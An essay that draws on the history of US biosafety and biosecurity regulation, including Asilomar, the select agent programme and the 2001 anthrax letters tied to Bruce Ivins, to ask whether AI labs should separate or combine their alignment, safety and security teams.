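# What the Separation of Biosafety and Biosecurity Teaches About Organizing AI Labs

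## What biosafety, biosecurity and the safety functions of an AI lab are

Biosafety and biosecurity both control risks in laboratories that work with dangerous microbes and toxins. Biosafety deals with accidents, such as a worker pricking a finger on a contaminated needle or a virus escaping through a faulty exhaust filter. Biosecurity deals with theft and misuse, such as an employee pocketing a vial or an outsider obtaining the method for making a strain more contagious. Some institutions and governments run the two under partly separate rules, committees and professions, while others run them as one programme. Companies that build advanced AI models face a similar choice about whether to separate or combine the staff who keep the models behaving as intended, those who prevent users from doing harm with them, and those who keep intruders out. Institutions and governments have been making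 this choice in the life sciences for decades, and investigators have documented some of the bad results in detail.

### Accidents and misuse in a laboratory

The World Health Organization's (WHO) *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) defines biosafety in its glossary as the containment principles, technologies and practices that prevent unintentional exposure to biological agents or their inadvertent release. It defines biosecurity as protecting, controlling and accounting for biological material and the related technology, information, equipment, skills and data. The purpose of biosecurity is to prevent unauthorized access, loss, theft, diversion, release and misuse, including use as a weapon. WHO calls the two together biological risk management.

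Intent mostly distinguishes biosafety from biosecurity, but WHO's definitions don't follow it exactly. WHO's biosecurity includes accidental loss, so a vial that a courier mislays is a biosecurity incident even if nobody meant any harm. WHO's entry for "accident" also includes negligence that leads to a theft, so a technician who forgets to lock the freezer has arguably failed at both biosafety and biosecurity.

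Biosafety and biosecurity also call for different ways of judging risk. For accidents, WHO combines the likelihood of an event with the severity of the harm, and assessors can at least try to count how often accidents such as dropped tubes happen. The likelihood of theft is harder to estimate because it depends on the thief's intentions. WHO therefore allows assessors of biosecurity risk to disregard likelihood and look mainly at the consequences. As a result, a competent biosafety assessor and a competent biosecurity assessor could inspect the same room and worry about different things.

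Farmers and ecologists also use "biosecurity" to mean keeping diseases, pests and invasive species away from crops, animals and ecosystems. The University of North Carolina's *Biological Safety Manual* notes that people in some countries use the word to mean "biosafety". Neither usage has much to do with theft from a laboratory, and the laboratory sense is the one relevant to AI labs.

The United States government keeps a list of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, called select agents, and federal law regulates who may possess, use or transfer them. The list includes the Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 66 listed agents and toxins and 276 laboratories that worked with them.

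Research can also produce dangerous knowledge, which a list of microbes does not cover. Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is legitimate life-science research whose results or products someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm, such as an experiment that makes a virus spread more easily or evade a vaccine. WHO prefers the term "high-consequence research" and treats it as a matter for both biosafety and biosecurity, because the altered virus could leak and the published method could serve as instructions. WHO wants such proposals to go first to an institutional biosafety committee (IBC), which reviews a research institution's biological work before it begins. IBCs originally looked at accident risk. According to *Implementation Update* (2025), a notice from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, the number of IBCs has grown into the thousands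 since NIH issued its guidelines on genetic engineering in 1976, and the committees have voluntarily taken on wider roles.

### One freezer

A laboratory that keeps a dangerous virus in a freezer needs an inventory of what each box holds, where it is and who is responsible for it. UNC counts the tracking of biological stocks as a component of both biosafety and biosecurity programmes. With an inventory, workers can check what is in a tube and take the right precautions before opening it, and a supervisor can notice if a tube is missing.

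Biosafety and biosecurity both fail without a record of what a laboratory holds. *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Haines and Gronvall, 2023) describes how a laboratory move on the NIH campus in July 2014 turned up a cardboard box from the 1950s containing six sealed vials of freeze-dried smallpox virus, two of which still held viable virus. Because the vials had gone unrecorded for decades, nobody could have known to handle the box with proper care or noticed if it had disappeared.

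(Inventories of living things do have a weakness that inventories of gold bars lack. Microbes multiply, so a thief could take a trace, grow a private stock and leave the count of vials unchanged. UNC concedes that exact quantities may be impractical to know, and suggests putting a named person in charge of the material instead.)

When the worker thaws a vial, she opens it inside a biological safety cabinet, an enclosed workbench whose airflow draws droplets away from her face and through a filter. The cabinet is mainly a biosafety measure, because it protects her if she spills the sample but does not stop her from taking it home.

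Staff vetting is mainly a security measure, since a clean criminal record doesn't prevent accidents. Haines and Gronvall explain that in the United States, anyone who wants access to select agents must submit fingerprints and a form for review by the FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group. For the agents with the highest risk of deliberate misuse, the employer must also screen the person beforehand and monitor them afterwards, partly through reports from colleagues. Vetting can also improve safety if screeners ask about drug and alcohol problems, as WHO recommends, because these make both accidents and theft more likely.

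Most measures serve both biosafety and biosecurity, like the inventory and unlike the cabinet or the background check. WHO's diagram of the field puts access restriction, training, transport and waste management in the overlap. This overlap is one reason WHO favours managing the two together.

### When safety wants openness and security wants secrecy

Biosafety and biosecurity can conflict even where they overlap. For example, standard biosafety practice is to put a sign on the freezer room's door with the name of the agent, its hazards, the precautions and the investigator's contact details. Cleaners and firefighters need this information, but it would also help a thief. UNC asks laboratories to find a compromise. Where no law requires a biosecurity programme, its default is to put the health and safety of workers and surroundings first.

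Incident reports raise the same problem on a larger scale. There is a strong case for sharing them, which *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017) makes with an example from aviation. In 1974 a TWA airliner crashed on its way into Dulles airport near Washington, killing 92 people. Investigators learned that a United Airlines flight had nearly crashed for the same reason weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached the rest of the industry. The Federal Aviation Administration responded with a no-fault system for reporting mistakes, however minor, and the accident rate has since fallen to about a third of its level in the early 1970s. Reporting doesn't explain the whole decline, since aircraft and air traffic control also improved. The two flights are better evidence for sharing reports, because we can see exactly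 which information would have helped and where it stopped.

Such reports are especially useful in laboratories, where most of what goes wrong starts with human error. Ritterson and Casagrande's firm modelled laboratory accidents for the NIH and estimated that someone was about 30 times as likely to respond wrongly to an exhaust fan's failure alarm as the fan was to fail. The firm found so little data on human error in biological laboratories that it mostly used rates from aerospace and nuclear power. Advisers to the US government recommended a no-fault reporting system for select agent work, modelled on the one in aviation, but Haines and Gronvall found that nobody had created it as of 2022.

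The case for secrecy is that an accident report also reveals that a particular laboratory has a particular microbe. Congress acted on this concern in the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, the statute behind the select agent list, which bars federal agencies from disclosing notifications of a release, theft or loss in response to freedom-of-information requests. These notifications are withheld in full, whereas the statute protects only the portions of inspection reports that identify a laboratory or its agents, and only if the agency decides that disclosure would endanger the public. When someone asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps run the select agent programme, for its reports to Congress on thefts, losses and releases, the CDC found 38 pages and redacted information in them under this provision.

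The secrecy has limits. The statute does not authorize withholding anything from Congress, and it allows summary statistics. The programme's annual reports show, for instance, 193 reports of releases in 2018. Without accounts of what happened, though, such a count alarms outsiders, and other laboratories learn very little from it. As Haines and Gronvall note, a vial that breaks in a high-containment room where everyone is wearing protective gear generates a release report even though the microbe has reached no one.

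Rules for IBCs have moved towards openness. Since June 2025 the NIH has expected institutions to post the minutes of IBC meetings on a public website, with appropriate redactions. A university could therefore be publishing the minutes of the committee that reviews its virus research while the government keeps the university's accident notifications confidential.

How deep the conflict goes is debatable. A reporting system could share lessons among laboratories, with names and locations removed, without opening its files to the public. Institutions also withhold information for reasons other than security, and outsiders cannot tell whether a redaction protects the public or a reputation. Ritterson and Casagrande found that institutions were reluctant to share incident data because they feared what others would do with it, including press coverage. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure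 events from 1975-2016*, a compilation of such incidents, describes incentives not to report at every level from the individual worker to the nation.

### The teams of an AI lab

An AI lab here is a company or institute that trains large AI models. Three of its functions correspond roughly to the concerns above.

The alignment team works on making models behave as intended. A typical task is to train a model on people's judgements of its answers, so that it learns to do what they meant and not just something similar. The safety team assesses dangerous capabilities and builds safeguards, chiefly against misuse, for the models the public uses. It might test whether a model can give a novice real help in producing a pathogen, and then build a filter to block such answers. The security team protects systems, data and model weights, and responds to intrusions. Its most characteristic job is to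 prevent theft of the weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, because whoever copies them has, for most purposes, copied the model.

Researchers, like labs, draw these lines differently. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) proposes dividing the field by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attack. The paper illustrates the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. To catch random errors, the sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes and compares. A checksum doesn't protect against deliberate changes, because an attacker can compute a new one to match the altered message. The sender then needs a code that depends on a secret key. A safeguard that works well against chance may not work at all against an opponent, just as a biosafety cabinet doesn't stop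 a thief.

Under that division, alignment belongs to safety, while theft of weights and attempts by users to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards belong to security. But the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, as Lin and colleagues observe, counts the prevention of malicious use as part of safety, and so does any lab whose safety team works mainly on misuse. "Safety" can thus mean something different in an AI lab than in a biology laboratory, where it refers to accidents. A team's work is a better guide than its name to which of these problems it handles.

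AI labs face a similar reporting problem. Openness about how a model works helps people find its faults, but Lin and colleagues warn that it can also reveal weaknesses to attackers.

### Separate from each other, or independent of the research

Functional separation means that different people, committees or regulators handle accident prevention and misuse prevention. Independence from research means that the people who check the work do not report to those who do it or profit from it. Either can exist without the other, though they are easy to confuse because both involve keeping groups of people apart.

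| | Checkers report to the research side | Checkers report to someone with no stake in the research |
|---|---|---|
| **Accidents and misuse together** | One officer covers both and answers to the head of the laboratory | One officer covers both and answers to an outside authority |
| **Accidents and misuse apart** | A safety officer and a security officer both answer to the head of the laboratory | A safety officer and a security officer each answer to an outside authority |

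In a laboratory in the lower left of the table, one person who wants the experiment finished can overrule both specialists, even though having two specialists and two sets of procedures may make the laboratory look well protected.

Real organizations fit the cells only approximately. The US select agent programme is joint in that it enforces both safety and security rules. GAO treats structural independence as a basic element of effective oversight. In 2017 it found that the programme was not independent of all the laboratories it oversees, because some belong to the same two government departments that run it. In Great Britain, by contrast, an independent health and safety agency oversees the laboratories.

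Independence matters most during escalation, when someone reports a warning sign to a person with the authority to stop the activity. WHO says a biosafety officer should report directly to senior management and have the power to prohibit work. It also recommends a chain of authority separate from that of the laboratories under review, but only "if the availability of experts allows", and it accepts that some biosafety officers will do laboratory work themselves. In a company, reporting directly to senior management may not make the officer independent, since senior managers usually profit from the research.

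Functional separation can occur in several places. A country may have one law on accidents and another on theft. An institution may set up a biosecurity committee beside its IBC, which WHO allows for, depending on the institution's size and work. Two officers may sit on the same committee but report to different managers. Or they may share a manager and an office while only one of them has permission to read the incident files, a difference in access that an organization chart won't show.

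This makes failures hard to interpret. If a laboratory with separate safety and security offices has a disaster, the separation may be to blame, or both offices may have answered to people who did not want to hear from them. In each case, did separating or combining accident prevention and misuse prevention change what people noticed and whether anyone stopped the work in time, or did that depend on how independent the checkers were of the research?

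## How the United States came to regulate accidents and misuse separately

The United States wrote its main rules on laboratory accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, and those on theft and misuse between 1996 and 2002. Biologists shaped the accident rules, which apply to laboratories mainly as a condition of their grants. Congress wrote the misuse rules, which have the force of law but cover only listed microbes and toxins.

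Before either set of rules existed, biosafety was partly a military secret. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* (2024) dates the first meeting of what became the American biosafety association to 1955, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, then the centre of the Army's biological weapons research. Everyone who attended was military, and the sessions were classified. The group began holding open sessions in 1957, and staff from the CDC and NIH were attending by the mid-1960s. President Nixon ended the weapons programme in 1969. A few years later, university biologists began writing safety rules for open laboratories.

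### What Asilomar left out

The accident rules go back to an experiment planned by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. He wanted to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can make hamster cells grow out of control, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. In June 1971 a colleague telephoned to object that the virus might also cause cancer in people, and Berg dropped the experiment some months later. Other biologists came to share the concern about recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and they paused some of the work. In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the research should proceed.

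The organizers of the Asilomar conference treated the risk of recombinant DNA research as one of accidents. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that the meeting was held to review progress in the research and discuss how to deal with its "potential biohazards."

Some participants wanted to discuss weapons as well. On the eve of the conference, a working group on plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another) argued that military uses might be the greatest hazard. The group wanted the final declaration to call for a treaty against building altered microbes for any military purpose. In his opening remarks, David Baltimore, one of the organizers, called recombinant DNA possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, but said "this meeting is not designed to deal with that question"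 (quoted in Cobb, 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*).

The organizers left that passage out. When participants asked why, Baltimore said it was deliberate, because the meeting had split over whether this was a practical question or a philosophical one about freedom of inquiry. Berg then proposed, as a compromise, that some experiments should not be done at all with any containment available at the time. Nearly everyone accepted this, but it replaced the working group's objection to a purpose with an objection to a level of hazard, which better containment might one day reduce. NIH's 1976 guidelines kept Berg's criterion and ruled out certain experiments for the time being because they were too hazardous.

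Accounts differ on why the organizers avoided the subject. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), they feared alarmist overreactions and claimed that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already dealt with the matter. Cobb's evidence casts doubt on the part about the treaty. Shortly after the meeting, Baltimore told the other organizers that an official from the US arms control agency had called to explain that the treaty covered new weapons too, which was apparently news to him. The treaty also did not come into force until 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar, according to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025).

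A treaty between governments does little to stop a thief in a university laboratory, and this one did not restrain every government. The Soviet Union signed it, but by the time of the Asilomar meeting had begun a secret weapons programme using recombinant DNA. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who had helped bring about Nixon's decision, could have pressed the issue of weapons at the meeting, but he did not attend, and Cobb found no sign in Meselson's or Berg's papers that Berg had considered inviting him.

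### Rules attached to grants

NIH's guidelines apply to research with recombinant DNA and, in later versions, synthetic DNA. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), a policy review for members of Congress, explains that they cover all such research at any institution that receives NIH funding for any of it. A project that a drug company sponsors at a university therefore falls under the guidelines if anyone at the university has an NIH grant for recombinant DNA research. A company with no NIH funding does not have to follow them, although Imperiale and Casadevall note that private companies have complied voluntarily.

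The scientist in charge of a project first assesses the microbe, which belongs to one of four risk groups. The lowest group contains organisms that don't make healthy adults ill, and the highest contains those that cause serious or lethal disease for which there is usually no treatment. The scientist then proposes containment, working practices, protective equipment and medical care for the staff. The institution's own biosafety committee reviews the proposal. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding.

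Laboratories turn to *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a manual that the CDC and NIH publish together, for the details of containment. It describes four biosafety levels. At level 1, staff can work on an open bench. At level 2, they restrict access during the work and use a cabinet for anything that might splash or spray. Level 3 is for microbes that can kill people who inhale them, and requires special engineering. Level 4 is for the most dangerous microbes, often those with no vaccine or treatment. The institution chooses the level itself, in consultation with the scientist who wants to do the experiment.

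The manual is only advice unless a funder makes following it a condition of a grant, as some federal agencies do. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2023) lists both the manual and NIH's guidelines as addressing only biosafety risks. A laboratory could follow both and still be poorly protected against theft.

### Rules attached to a list

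Congress began to regulate laboratories' transfers of dangerous agents in 1996, when it told the health department to list the agents and write rules for moving them. Under those rules, a laboratory had to register before it sent or received a listed agent, but a laboratory that only stored agents it already had did not have to register.

The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred certain categories of people from having listed agents. In 2002, after someone mailed letters containing anthrax, Congress extended regulation from transfers to possession and use, and added a parallel list of agents that threaten animals and plants. According to the CDC, the first rules under the 2002 law took effect on 7 February 2003. The CDC and the agriculture department now jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, and the law requires them to review the lists at least every two years. The latest review led to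 a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that removed several entries, including a mildew that infects maize.

A laboratory that wants to work with a listed agent must register, regardless of who funds the research. Its application names the agents, rooms, people and work involved. The laboratory also needs written plans for security, biosafety and incident response. Inspectors then visit to check that the laboratory matches its paperwork. If they are satisfied, the programme issues a certificate, which the laboratory must usually renew every three years. Inspectors can return before then, with or without notice.

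The FBI's records check on each person with access is also valid for three years. According to the annual report of the Federal Select Agent Program, 8,902 people had approval at the end of 2024. That year the FBI identified 18 people whom the law barred from access. Seven of them were in the country unlawfully, six had serious criminal convictions and three used illegal drugs. The check compares a person's records with a list of disqualifications, so it would not catch someone with a clean record and bad intentions.

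The programme can suspend or revoke a laboratory's registration, refer the laboratory to investigators who can seek fines, or notify the FBI of a possible crime. In 2024 it suspended or revoked no registrations and referred one institution for failures in its inventory and records.

| | NIH guidelines | Biosafety manual | Select agent rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Recombinant or synthetic DNA research at an institution with NIH money for such research | Work with infectious microbes | Possession, use or transfer of a listed agent |
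| **Risks** | Accidents | Accidents | Misuse and accidents |
| **Main reviewer** | The institution's own IBC | The institution itself | The CDC or the agriculture department, with FBI checks |
| **Force** | Funding condition | Advice, unless a funder requires it | Law |

The United States built a safety system first. It later added the select agent rules, which cover security and also contain their own accident rules, but only for a small number of agents.

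The two also differ in their independence from research. An IBC belongs to the institution whose work it reviews, while select agent inspectors come from outside, except when they inspect their own departments' laboratories. If the select agent programme were found to catch more problems than IBCs do, we couldn't tell from the American arrangement alone whether that was because it handles safety and security together, because its inspectors are outsiders, or because it is backed by law.

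### One bacterium through every review

Suppose a university team with an NIH grant wants to study *Francisella tularensis*, the bacterium that causes tularemia. The team plans to disable one gene and see whether the bacterium can still infect mice. It will also insert an antibiotic resistance gene, a common way to pick out the altered cells. The bacterium is on the select agent list in Tier 1, the group with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse.

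The project faces at least the following reviews:

1. The funder and the university consider whether the results could be misused, under a dual-use policy that a presidential order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace.
2. The IBC reviews the genetic modification, the containment and the protection of the staff. A separate committee reviews the use of mice.
3. The select agent programme reviews the change to the university's registration. In 2024 it approved 126 new lines of work and 551 modifications to existing ones.
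4. The FBI checks anyone on the team who does not yet have approval, and the university adds the further screening that Tier 1 agents require.
5. The select agent programme decides whether the resistance gene makes this a restricted experiment. It does if the bacterium is not known to acquire the resistance naturally and if the change could make the disease harder to control. The team may then not begin without the programme's specific approval.
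6. If the team needs a strain from another laboratory, the programme must approve the transfer before anyone ships it.

Several of these reviews repeat one another. The IBC and the select agent inspectors both judge containment, often using the same manual. NIH's guidelines also describe transfers of drug resistance in nearly the same terms as the select agent rules, and require NIH's approval for them as well as the IBC's. If a team member is pricked by a needle carrying the altered bacterium, the university must send separate reports to the select agent programme and NIH.

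The repeated checks mostly concern accidents. Only the select agent programme and the FBI look closely at who could take the bacterium. A second review of containment might be worthwhile, since the university's own committee does the first, but it does not make up for a missing review of the risk of theft.

Changing the example shows where the gaps are. If the same team switches to a dangerous bacterium that is not on the list, the IBC still reviews the modification, but the FBI checks, registration and inspections no longer apply. If the team also leaves the bacterium unmodified, NIH's guidelines don't apply either, and the project gets a committee review only if the university has broadened its IBC's role, as many have.

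Finally, suppose a start-up modifies the unlisted bacterium with private money and no federal grants. The manual is advice, the guidelines are optional and the select agent rules don't apply. The start-up still has to follow general workplace safety standards, which *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy* (Gillum, 2025) lists among the rules for industry laboratories, along with their internal policies. No federal biosafety or biosecurity reviewer has to see the experiment before it begins. The Congressional Research Service says it is hard to know how much private research would come under review if the federal rules were extended to it.

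Criminal law does apply to the start-up. In *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), a former FBI agent replying to Gillum points out that federal law forbids turning biology into a weapon, or possessing highly hazardous material without a peaceful purpose. The crime depends on intent rather than on a list of organisms. The law gives police grounds to act once they suspect a violation, but nobody has to review a project beforehand for signs of bad intent.

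A list also works poorly for unexpected risks. Critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service say a list "assumes that we already know what to worry about". Gillum, who has worked in biosafety for more than 30 years, gives an example with ordinary *E. coli*. Researchers remove a gene to learn what it does, then put it back on a plasmid to confirm the result. Occasionally the bacterium grows a shaggy coat of filaments, a change that can accompany a greater ability to cause disease. The proposal would have looked harmless to any reviewer, so dealing with the risk depends on the junior scientist at the bench recognizing it and feeling able to tell someone.

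### What the overlap costs

In a 2010 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), Dias and colleagues tried to measure how much the security laws hindered research. They examined publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the 2002 law, with an unlisted bacterium for comparison. The numbers of papers and authors on the two listed agents grew after 2002, but each dollar of funding produced fewer papers. The new rules probably explain some of that drop. However, biodefence funding for this small field also rose sharply after the anthrax letters, and I would expect papers per dollar to fall in such a field even without new rules, because new laboratories take years to build and new teams take years to publish.

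*Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (Gillum and Vogel, 2026) draws on a national survey of biosafety professionals, workshops, and a two-day discussion in Arizona in March 2026. Participants, who run the reviews, described the same research going through several frameworks, with delays, conflicting decisions, and sometimes requirements that could not all be met. They also described work that no office was clearly responsible for. Staff spent time making decisions easy to defend to an auditor, which does not always make the work safer.

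This testimony is useful but limited. The participants work in biosafety and would gain from the paper's main recommendations, which include more authority and funding for biosafety staff. Gillum and Vogel do not quantify the hours or money lost. They see no clear evidence that the repeated reviews improve safety, but accidents that a second reviewer prevented would be very hard to count.

The Federal Select Agent Program's own figures are mixed. One of the seven new registrations it approved in 2024 came from a 2019 application, though the delay may have been because the applicant was still building its laboratory. The program issues inspection reports fairly quickly. In 2025 it took 19 business days on average to issue a final report and met its 30-day target 88% of the time. The number of registered institutions has mostly fallen since 2015, to 230 at the end of 2024. The three that withdrew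 that year said they no longer needed listed agents, though they may have meant that the agents were no longer worth the paperwork.

Gillum proposes a single National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency to oversee the whole field, with common definitions and standards for universities, government and industry. This could remove much of the duplication in the tularemia example, provided that the agency replaced the existing reviews instead of adding another. Merging safety and security staff inside each university would do less, because NIH and the select agent programme would still require separate reviews of containment.

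Gillum and Vogel also found that some biosafety staff soften, delay or withhold warnings because they fear losing influence or being seen as obstructive. Gillum and Vogel attribute much of this to reporting lines and authority, and recommend giving staff enough independence from competing institutional pressures to act on a risk. Neither kind of merger would solve this problem, because it concerns the staff's independence from research, not whether the same officer also handles security.

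### Thefts, losses and releases

The 2002 laws require a yearly report to Congress on thefts, losses and releases, as the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021) explains. For 2024 the programme counted no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases, a term that includes exposures inside the laboratory. It found that 42 of the releases carried little or no risk of exposure. Employers offered medical checks or treatment to 945 people after most of the other releases, and nobody fell ill.

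On these numbers alone, accidents seem common and theft rare. Earlier years look similar. In *Records Reveal Safety Lapses, Violations at US Labs*, the campaign group Judicial Watch reports 219 releases, 13 losses and no thefts for 2019, quoting government documents it obtained. The CDC's figures for 2003 to 2006 are far lower, with five releases in almost four years, but they include only the cases that investigators confirmed out of 83 reports. The difference therefore doesn't show that laboratories have become more dangerous since.

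Accidents are easier to notice than thefts, though. A worker usually knows about a needle prick, but a careful thief leaves nothing to report, especially if a trace of the microbe is enough to grow more. Of the nine losses in 2024, the laboratory recovered one, and the programme attributed the other eight to record-keeping errors, such as failing to update the inventory after using up a vial. That explanation is probably right in most cases, but a thief who worked in the laboratory would want a missing vial to look like this kind of mistake. The programme therefore has a good reason to send every loss to the FBI, as it does now.

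Unregistered laboratories, such as those in hospitals, submitted 190 of the 273 release reports and accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical attention, so the reports also mostly do not reflect how registered laboratories perform. In a typical case, a technician might handle a patient's sample on an open bench and learn only later that it contains a listed bacterium. General biosafety practice could have prevented this, but registration, FBI checks and inspections could not, because nobody knew that the agent was there.

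Other events are left out of the count. Gillum and Vogel report that existing systems often fail to capture near misses. Some laboratories hold listed agents without knowing it, as NIH did with its forgotten smallpox. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* summarizes a proposed federal rule under which anyone who discovered an unregistered agent would have to report it immediately, on a new form instead of the one for thefts, losses and releases. And if a worker at the start-up was infected with the modified but unlisted bacterium, or took it home, there would be no reason to tell the select agent programme.

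## The 2001 anthrax letters and the Army laboratory at Fort Detrick

Theft from a laboratory is hardest to notice when the thief works there. The US government believes that the anthrax in the letters of 2001 came from an insider at the Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID) at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The institute develops vaccines and other defences against biological weapons. Soon after the attacks, a scientist there found anthrax spores outside the sealed rooms. The Army investigated this as a safety failure, and the scientist later became the FBI's main suspect.

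### The case against Bruce Ivins

In September and October 2001, someone mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and to news organizations in New York and Florida. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), at least 22 people fell ill. Eleven had skin infections. The other eleven had inhaled the spores, and five of them died. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which scientists isolated in Texas in 1981 and sent to USAMRIID.

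Some spores from the letters grew into odd-looking colonies because of mutations. The FBI collected samples of the Ames strain from laboratories and searched them for the same mutations. By 2007 the search had led investigators to a flask labelled RMR-1029. It belonged to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked at the institute since 1980 and helped develop anthrax vaccines. Other people also had access to the flask, but investigators say they ruled them all out through interviews, alibis and laboratory records. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no court tested the evidence. The Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone.

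The genetic evidence does not settle his guilt. The FBI asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the bureau's laboratory work. In 2011 the council's committee found the genetic evidence consistent with a link to the flask, but weaker than the Justice Department had stated. Rockwood (2011) reports in *The Anthrax Files* that the committee said nobody could reach a definitive conclusion about the anthrax's origins from the science alone. The FBI replied that its case rested on the whole investigation. According to its report for the National Academies, the committee had no mandate to judge the rest of that case, including the handwriting and psychological evidence.

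Much of the remaining evidence is circumstantial. For example, Ivins spent unusually long nights in the laboratory just before each mailing, and he told the FBI that he sometimes went there to escape stress at home. Some colleagues continued to defend his innocence, according to The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree*. But even if he did not send the letters, the institute's handling of him is informative, because he broke its safety rules and kept his access for years.

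### Spores outside the sealed rooms

The institute was also the main forensic laboratory for the letters. Ivins analysed the powder from the envelope addressed to Senator Tom Daschle. His junior technician was helping another division with the same evidence, and Ivins later said she had worried about how safely that division was handling it.

In December 2001, without asking anyone, Ivins swabbed about 20 places in the office he shared with two technicians, including the junior technician's desk, computer and telephone. About half of the samples grew what looked like anthrax. He bleached the affected areas and told his senior technician, but not the junior technician, whose desk he had cleaned, or anyone in charge. In a sworn statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthrax Leaks Blamed on Lax Safety Habits*, he said he had kept no records because someone might obtain them through a freedom-of-information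 request. He also said he had not wanted to alarm an already very busy institute.

On 8 April 2002, two researchers noticed that anthrax had leaked from their flasks and formed a crust on the glass. A nasal swab from one of them contained spores, but the researcher was vaccinated and did not fall ill, according to The Washington Times (2006). One of Ivins's supervisors tested the laboratory and found light contamination, including on the inner handle of the pass-box, a hatch for moving material out of the sealed area. She concluded that nothing had escaped. Ivins disagreed, and she ordered him not to take samples without the division chief's approval.

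He took them anyway on 15 and 16 April, and found spores on the outer side of the pass-box, in the men's changing room and in his office. This time he reported the results. His supervisor was furious, but her own sampling confirmed contamination outside the sealed area. An Army team then took 1,074 samples across the building and confirmed virulent anthrax in two of them, from a locker in the men's changing room and a bookcase in Ivins's office.

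Colonel David Hoover of the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research led the inquiry and finished it in May 2002. He could not determine where the spores had come from. They might have arrived on shipping containers for the letter samples, or leaked from the laboratories several times over an unknown period. The investigators found three strains outside the laboratories, one of them a harmless vaccine strain, which makes a single leak less likely. Hoover criticized the Fort Detrick institute for not routinely monitoring and decontaminating its sealed laboratories, and for sometimes leaving safety supervision to people with too little training.

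CIDRAP's *Anthrax escapes lab room at USAMRIID; one worker exposed* (2002) quoted a spokesman as saying during the inquiry that the institute had never before found dangerous spores outside a containment laboratory. But according to the Army's report, cited in The Washington Times (2008), no rule required routine checks for contamination inside or outside the sealed laboratories, so earlier leaks could easily have gone unnoticed.

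Hoover was independent of the laboratory, but his institute and USAMRIID both belonged to the Army's medical research command. Staff still spoke to him frankly. One laboratory supervisor suspected that the safety programme was more about "insulating the institute from criticism" than protecting workers, and said some colleagues might not report lapses in future because of the trouble this episode had caused.

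### One set of facts, two readings

The 2002 inquiry was a safety inquiry into how the spores had escaped and which procedures had failed. The institute disciplined nobody for safety violations. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, told the Los Angeles Times that long-standing contamination was a security threat too, because anyone who could enter a contaminated area could collect some spores and grow more.

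At about the same time, a team from Sandia National Laboratories and auditors from the Army inspector general's office were reviewing the institute's security. Each wrote a report in 2002, marked for official use only, according to PBS. The FBI was meanwhile running its criminal investigation. The institute eventually improved both safety and security, with better monitoring and training, better records of its microbes, video surveillance and tighter access controls. But none of this led anyone to restrict Ivins's access. Scientific American's *A steady stream of clues pointed to Ivins during FBI anthrax investigation* recounts that the New York Times later listed his secret swabbing among the clues FBI agents had dismissed.

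By 2010 the Department of Justice was treating the swabbing as evidence of guilt. It reported that 27% of Ivins's samples were positive, compared with 0.18% of the Army team's, and inferred that he knew where to look because he had contaminated those places himself. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Ivins's figure includes every sample with confirmed anthrax bacteria, while the team's includes only virulent anthrax. Seven of Ivins's 27 positives were not the Ames strain. He also chose places close to the laboratory or to his technician's work, while the team surveyed the whole building. He said that he had also swabbed harder and looked for dusty corners.

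His behaviour fits either account. A guilty man would have had good reason to clean up quietly in December, but less reason to defy an order in April and then report himself, unless he wanted an innocent explanation on record for the spores in his office.

A joint safety and security inquiry might still have identified Ivins sooner. In the spring of 2002 the FBI was looking for someone with access to the Ames strain. The safety investigators knew that Ivins, who had such access, had found spores in his office, bleached them and avoided keeping records. Other records showed how late at night he had worked before the mailings. Together, these facts would have given investigators good grounds to question him closely, without opening his medical file. They would not have been proof, because the institute was also handling spores from the letters. The inquiry would not have prevented the attacks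 either, since the last victim died in November 2001 and Ivins did his first swabbing in December.

### What people knew about his fitness

To prevent the attacks, someone would have had to act on earlier information. After Ivins's death, a federal judge authorized a panel of psychiatrists and other experts to examine his medical records and the FBI's files. The Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel published its 285-page report in 2011, with the most sensitive medical details removed. *Panel*, an Associated Press article published by CBS News, summarizes the report.

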